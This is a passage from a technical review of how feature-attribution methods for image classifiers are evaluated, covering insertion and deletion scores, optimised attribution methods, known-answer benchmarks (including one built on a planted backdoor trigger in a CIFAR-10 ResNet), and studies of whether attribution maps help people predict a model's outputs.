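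The symmetric gain can also rank methods differently on different networks. *LibraGrad* (2024) reports a version based on accuracy for several vision transformers. AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation for transformers, beats raw attention weights by 72.7 to 64.3 on one network and loses by 49.6 to 60.1 on another. A random order scores about 50 instead of zero, so these scores must be on a different scale from the original ones, and readers cannot compare the two directly.

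Papers that use the score differ in how cautiously they treat the fill. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) used the score to compare many versions of perturbation-based methods, with the mean colour as the only fill. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for a family of vision networks called VMamba, chose the mean colour in advance as its main fill and then repeated the test with blur. Testing a second fill is safer because the score does not remove the effect of the fill.

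### What a difference hides

Suppose method A has a MoRF area of 0.20 and a LeRF area of 0.60, while method B has 0.30 and 0.70. Both have a gain of 0.40, but A is better at finding the pixels that affect the classifier's output most, and B is better at finding the ones that affect it least. Someone who sees only the gain would miss this difference.

The same thing happens in Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model, where deletion and insertion rank the three attributions in opposite orders. The differences between the two scores are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8, so one attribution ranks first and the other two tie, although one of the tied attributions is 0.6 better on deletion and the other is 0.6 better on insertion.

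*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports insertion, deletion and their difference for ten methods. On an InceptionV3 network that classifies flowers, the difference is almost the same for Integrated Gradients (0.2551) and Blur Integrated Gradients (0.2556), which follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one. Integrated Gradients is better on insertion (0.3247 against 0.3140), but the blur version is better on deletion (0.0584 against 0.0696).

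The difference can also pick a winner that neither test ranks first. These are three of the ten methods on a ResNet18 that classifies breeds of pets:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMP | **0.0661** | 0.5315 | 0.4655 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.0766 | 0.6228 | **0.5462** |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.1027 | **0.6237** | 0.5210 |

SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on a few features, is best on deletion. Spectral Integrated Gradients, the paper's own method, is best on insertion. The blur version comes second on both and first on the difference between the two scores. It is a reasonable choice for someone who cares equally about both tests, but would be the wrong one for someone who cares about only one.

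The formula weights insertion and deletion equally, but they may not affect the ranking equally. In all nine combinations of dataset and network in the paper, the ten methods' insertion scores span a wider range than their deletion scores, so insertion has more influence on the difference. On the VGG16 that classifies pets, for example, the range is 0.210 for insertion and 0.046 for deletion. Spectral Integrated Gradients has the best difference in seven of the nine combinations and the best insertion score in six, but the best deletion score in only three.

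The paper says that taking the difference cancels the bias from altering the images, but it cancels only bias that raises or lowers both scores by the same amount. For example, a fill that favours coarse maps on insertion and sharp maps on deletion would still affect the result.

Reporting both components avoids these problems, and the tester has to compute them anyway. The components also reveal interactions if their sum differs between methods tested with the same fill, as it does for A and B (0.80 and 1.00).

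### Methods trained to maximise the score

Several recent attribution methods directly optimise these scores. Ra-NEM, proposed by Møller and colleagues, attaches a small network to a classifier whose weights stay fixed. For each training image, the small network produces a map. The training procedure picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zero, noise or blur, and rewards the small network if the classifier still gives the original class a high probability.

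The average of this reward over all values of k is the area under the insertion curve. Selecting the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so the procedure adds random noise to the map before sorting it and backpropagates through a smooth approximation of the selection. Schinagl and colleagues solve the same problem for their AHA method with a smooth version of sorting.

Møller and colleagues argue that maximising insertion also optimises deletion, but their argument applies to the usual deletion score only if features do not interact. The training never directly rewards a drop in the output when the top-ranked pixels are removed.

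That makes the minimal deletion set a useful test for Ra-NEM. It measures what share of the image the tester has to remove before the prediction changes, so a low share is good. With a zero fill, these were the averages:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.168 | 0.212 |
| RISE | 0.242 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.313 | 0.532 |

Ra-NEM is clearly better on both networks. Training it by keeping important pixels seems to help even when the test removes them. But this is still a removal test that uses one of the fills from training, so it is not fully independent evidence of faithfulness.

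Møller and colleagues also ran two tests that a method can pass without being faithful. When they added slight noise to the image, Ra-NEM's maps changed least on average, although two other methods were more stable on ResNet50 and two on ConvNeXt. When they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, the new maps had an average correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones, so the maps depend on the classifier.

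Optimising one kind of score does not guarantee a good result on another, as MDA's low rank on average drop showed. Ra-NEM came only fifth on VGG16 even on the score it optimises. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map in one pass, without checking how the classifier responds to changes in that image. RISE makes thousands of such checks and takes about 17 seconds per test on VGG16, compared with 0.002 seconds for Ra-NEM.

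A trained method's rank also depends partly on how much computation its developers used to train it for the score. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM scored 0.617 when training used eight values of k per image at each step. With one value it scored 0.520, which would have ranked it below RISE (0.568).

A metric used as a training target is no longer an independent check on the method trained with it. If the metric has a flaw, such as rewarding maps that exploit the classifier's reaction to a fill, the method may learn to use it. One experiment suggests that Ra-NEM does not depend much on any single fill. On ConvNeXt, versions trained with only blur, only noise or only zero scored 0.450, 0.465 and 0.464, against 0.468 for the version trained with all three. But the classifier may react similarly to masked images whatever the fill, and this experiment would not detect a method that relied on that.

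*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly, examines the classifier's internal computation, and raises a more basic objection, that insertion and deletion measure only the output. A high insertion score shows that the kept pixels are enough to produce the class along one particular sequence of altered images, but the classifier might compute the class differently from how it did on the full image. The map would then identify a sufficient set of pixels without explaining the original prediction.

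Optimised methods are still useful for judging the others, because they show what scores are attainable. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM reaches 0.468 on insertion minus deletion, while Integrated Gradients gets 0.332 and RISE 0.253. Comparing only Integrated Gradients and RISE would show which scores higher, but not how far both are below an attainable score.

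## Tests with a known answer, and tests with people

For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the correct attribution, so when two metrics conflict, we can't tell which one is wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for outside standards by using models simple enough to read, planting evidence in networks, redesigning the removal test, and measuring whether explanations help people predict a model's output.

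### A decision tree as the standard

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes/no questions, each about one feature. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained such trees on images, using pixels as the features. To explain an output, they weighted each pixel on the image's path through the tree by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at a question, and gave all other pixels zero. They considered this explanation perfect, so a metric that gave it less than a perfect score had to be wrong.

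They used two datasets of 52,000 synthetic images, each 128 × 128 pixels. The first shows circles, squares and crosses on black, and the second shows the same shapes on textured backgrounds. The tree had to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape the image contained. These are the average scores on 2,000 images from each dataset:

| Metric | Score the paper expects | Black background | Textured background |
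|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to out-of-distribution inputs, since black fill blends into a black background but not into a texture.

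However, two of the expected scores are doubtful. A perfect explanation doesn't necessarily have an AOPC of 1, and the exact attributions scored 0.75 in the linear example from Edin and colleagues. Infidelity compares attributions directly with changes in output, but impurity is on a different scale, so attributions that rank the pixels correctly can still get a very bad score.

The weights may also be wrong. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if pixels A and B are both bright and 0 otherwise, and checks A first. When both are bright, darkening either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so they matter equally. But if each pixel is bright in half of the training images, independently of the other, a quarter of the images that reach the check on A are labeled 1, compared with half of those that reach the check on B. The labels are more mixed at B, so weighting by impurity gives B more weight. A metric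 that compares attributions with drops in output should therefore not give this explanation a perfect score.

The study also scored only one explanation per image. A metric that scores the best explanation 0.3 could still rank methods correctly if it scores every worse explanation lower. Zheng and colleagues did test rankings by adding noise to attribution maps, but they compared only versions of the same map, so their test cannot show whether Grad-CAM should rank above Integrated Gradients.

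### A planted trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a network during training. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) planted one by stamping a trigger pattern on a tenth of the training images and changing their labels to one target class (*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*). A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 assigned every stamped test image to the target class. It still classified 92.8% of the clean images correctly, against 94.3% for a network without the backdoor. The trigger must therefore have caused the target-class predictions on the stamped images.

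The tester stamps the trigger onto a clean image, uses an attribution method to explain the target class, and replaces the top-ranked pixels with those from the clean image. If the method has found the trigger, the network should predict the original class again. A good method has a low attack success rate, which is the share of images the network still assigns to the target class, and a high trigger recall, which is the share of the trigger's pixels ranked near the top.

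Copying back clean pixels is meant to prevent the shape of the removed region from revealing the class. If the trigger covers only part of the image, the stamped and clean versions are identical everywhere else, so copying pixels there leaves no trace of the mask. Inside the trigger, copying restores the original pixels instead of leaving a hole. The tester also never retrains the network on the restored images, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from the masks.

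A half-restored trigger is still an unusual input, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some distribution shift remains. Trigger recall avoids this problem because it does not require running the network on the restored image.

They tested nine attribution methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a dataset of traffic signs. Gradient methods and the Integrated Gradients family generally did better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad, a related method that also produces coarse maps. SmoothGrad and AGI, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses adversarial images as references, were best at locating the trigger. The order varied somewhat by dataset. Gradient methods were ahead on CIFAR-10, and the Integrated Gradients family was ahead on traffic signs.

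The methods' settings also affected their scores. Gradient methods, for instance, did better with absolute values, and Grad-CAM did better when it explained probabilities instead of raw class scores. Yang and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose these settings for each family.

This test provides a firmer but narrower standard than the decision tree. It shows which pixels belong to the trigger, but not how much each one matters or how the network recognises a cat. A method with fine-grained maps may be good at finding a planted pattern without being good at explaining ordinary predictions.

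### Deleting one patch at a time

The in-domain single deletion score applies to ordinary photographs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each image into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the class score falls. They then check whether the attribution method ranks the patches in the same order:

Score = average over images of the Spearman correlation between [attribution summed over each patch] and [drop in class score without that patch]

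Before the test, they fine-tune the classifier on images, half of which have one random patch deleted. The classifier then sees the same kinds of images in training and testing, in the same proportions.

Chance alone decides which patch disappears during training, so knowing the class C leaves the uncertainty H about the mask M unchanged:

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C) = 0

The classifier therefore cannot learn the class from the position of the hole. One fine-tuned network is also enough for all the attribution methods, unlike in ROAR.

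Fine-tuning changed the ResNet-50 only slightly. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9% on intact images, and from 41.9% to 54.0% when the most damaging patch was deleted from each image. The probability the model gave the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

The choice of fill hardly affected the ranking. The ranking with a zero fill correlated at 0.99 with the one for random values and 0.96 with the one for blur. These rankings were much more stable than the deletion rankings in Picard and colleagues' study. But Hesse and colleagues trained the network for each fill and deleted only one patch at a time, and either could explain the stability.

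They compared the score with three other tests. Two use the original ResNet-50. One of these deletes pixels in steps, and the other deletes them once, without fine-tuning. The third test uses synthetic images from *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), which contains 50 invented bird species whose beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails can be removed one at a time. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce an unfamiliar input. The table shows how some of the 19 methods rank on each test.

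| Method | Incremental deletion | Single deletion, original network | Single deletion, fine-tuned network | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random references | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 18 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| RISE | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 14 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

Across all 19 methods, the rankings from single deletion with and without fine-tuning correlate at 0.89. Single deletion's rankings correlate less with those from incremental deletion, at 0.37 with fine-tuning and 0.64 without. Switching from many deletions to one therefore changes the ranking more than fine-tuning does. This could be because single deletions miss interactions between patches or leave a more natural image.

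Signed attributions may also do badly partly because they describe the intact image, while the test goes on to use images with most of their pixels missing. On incremental deletion, where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.162 with signed values and 0.264 with absolute values. But when Hesse and colleagues recomputed the attributions after every step, the signed versions of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients became the best methods.

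### Why single deletions favour one kind of importance

The "correct" answer in this test is an attribution map made by occlusion, so an occlusion method that used the same 16 patches and the same fill on the fine-tuned network would score exactly 1. Like infidelity with single-feature perturbations, the test cannot detect features that matter only in combination.

In the four-feature model of Shanklin and colleagues, turning off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The three attributions would therefore score as follows:

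| Attribution | Single deletion score | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1.0 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 0.4 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | −0.6 | 19 |

The two metrics rank the attributions in opposite orders, even though this example has no leakage or distribution shift. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model in which each feature acts independently. They argue that any explanation has to simplify the model, and that there is no single correct way to do so.

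The assumption also helps explain why BagNet, a network designed to be easier to interpret, got the highest score. It scored 0.797, while the best attribution method on the ResNet-50 scored 0.255. BagNet extracts evidence from small patches separately, so it is closer to an additive model than the ResNet-50 is.

Researchers have also trained language models for the test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa on partly masked text, so that masking words in a test no longer produces unfamiliar input. This did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of changing the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Neither approach can be used to explain an existing model without retraining it.

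### Subtracting the attribution from the image

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, by Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), removes a direction instead of individual pixels. The method treats the attribution v as a vector and subtracts it from the image x, giving x − v. This can leave a visible pattern that reveals the class, so the method adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a natural-looking image. It then retrains the classifier at increasing strengths of subtraction and counts how many images the classifier has misclassified at any strength so far.

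Park and colleagues object that ROAR erases each pixel completely or not at all. If either of two pixels is enough to reveal the class, a retrained classifier fails only after both are erased, so ROAR cannot distinguish a method that ranks the two correctly from one that swaps them.

To demonstrate this, they created data with 64 features, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They then added increasing noise to the correct attribution. GOAR gave the noisier versions worse scores, while ROAR and ROAD scored all versions the same. But all 64 features are equally informative, so no removal order is better than another, and a test that uses only the order should give a tie.

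They also used three tabular datasets with models whose important features are known. They scored how well each attribution method matched those features on six measures, then correlated these scores with the results of each test, which gave 18 correlations for each test. The correlations were all positive for GOAR (0.15 to 1.00), all negative for ROAR (−0.37 to −0.92), and mostly negative for EVAL-X.

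On three image datasets and three other tabular datasets, GOAR consistently ranked gradient saliency and SmoothGrad highest. On the image datasets, all the methods scored worse than random attributions under ROAR and ROAD. The same happened under GOAR without the diffusion step, because the retrained classifier learned the patterns that subtraction left behind.

However, GOAR's way of changing the input also favors some attribution methods over others. The earlier linear model, with weights (5, 1, 2) and input (0.2, 3, 1), shows this if we leave out the diffusion step and retraining. Moving the input one unit against the gradient lowers the output by 5.5, while moving it one unit against gradient times input lowers it by only 3.2. On a linear model, no step of the same length lowers the output more than one against the gradient. Yet gradient times input did better when the tester deleted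 the same features by setting them to zero. The two tests measure different things, and Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

### Whether maps help people predict a model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people predict what a classifier will do. They recruited 1,150 online participants for three tasks. The first used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused.

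In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, depending on their group, one kind of attribution map or none. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps, so a map could not reveal the answer. The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, combined over the three rounds. Bold marks scores significantly better than having no map.

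| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The deletion score predicted usefulness poorly. If anything, the relationship was negative, as some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful. Insertion and μFidelity, a version of faithfulness correlation, predicted usefulness no better. Each task had only six attribution methods, so these estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to prefer any of the three metrics.

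A faithful map can be useless if people cannot understand it. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of listing all of a classifier's parameters. The list would be completely faithful, but a person would learn almost nothing from it. In the husky task, simpler maps tended to be more useful, though the results for leaves were inconclusive.

The level of detail matters too. Grad-CAM's broad regions suit a network that relies on snow or grass, while gradient saliency can mark the veins and edges of a leaf. Noisy saliency maps on the husky images made it hard to see that the network was using the whole background.

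A map also shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If it marks a fox's ears, a person still can't tell whether their length or their shape mattered. Colin and colleagues found that the marked regions looked more alike between the two fox species than in most of the other comparisons. They suggest that maps stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. But the Integrated Gradients maps of the leaves did help people, even though their marked regions were at least as similar as those for any method on the foxes (0.411 against a maximum of 0.410).

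### Different tests, different winners

Comparing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients is useful because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, which often helps on insertion, while Integrated Gradients' are detailed, which often helps on deletion. Higher scores are better throughout the table. A FunnyBirds score of 0.5 means no correlation.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental deletion on ImageNet | 0.537 | 0.162 |
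| Single deletion, fine-tuned network | 0.236 | 0.196 |
| FunnyBirds | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Usefulness, huskies and wolves | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Usefulness, leaves | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Grad-CAM does better than Integrated Gradients on the ImageNet tests and the husky task, but worse on FunnyBirds. The Integrated Gradients family also generally beat Grad-CAM in the backdoor benchmark. On the leaves, the difference between the two is negligible. Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on FunnyBirds changed from one network to another, and they doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods properly.

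The evidence on SmoothGrad is mixed too. It did well on GOAR and the backdoor benchmark, and it helped people on two tasks. In the single deletion test, smoothing lowered the scores of gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. But that test did not include plain SmoothGrad, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

These outside standards therefore mostly add new rankings instead of settling the existing conflicts. The clearest result is that the metric ROAR, in MoRF order, contradicted the known answers in all 18 comparisons by Park and colleagues. It also largely did so for Grad-CAM maps in the noise test by Zheng and colleagues. No such test shows whether insertion or deletion is generally right when they disagree.
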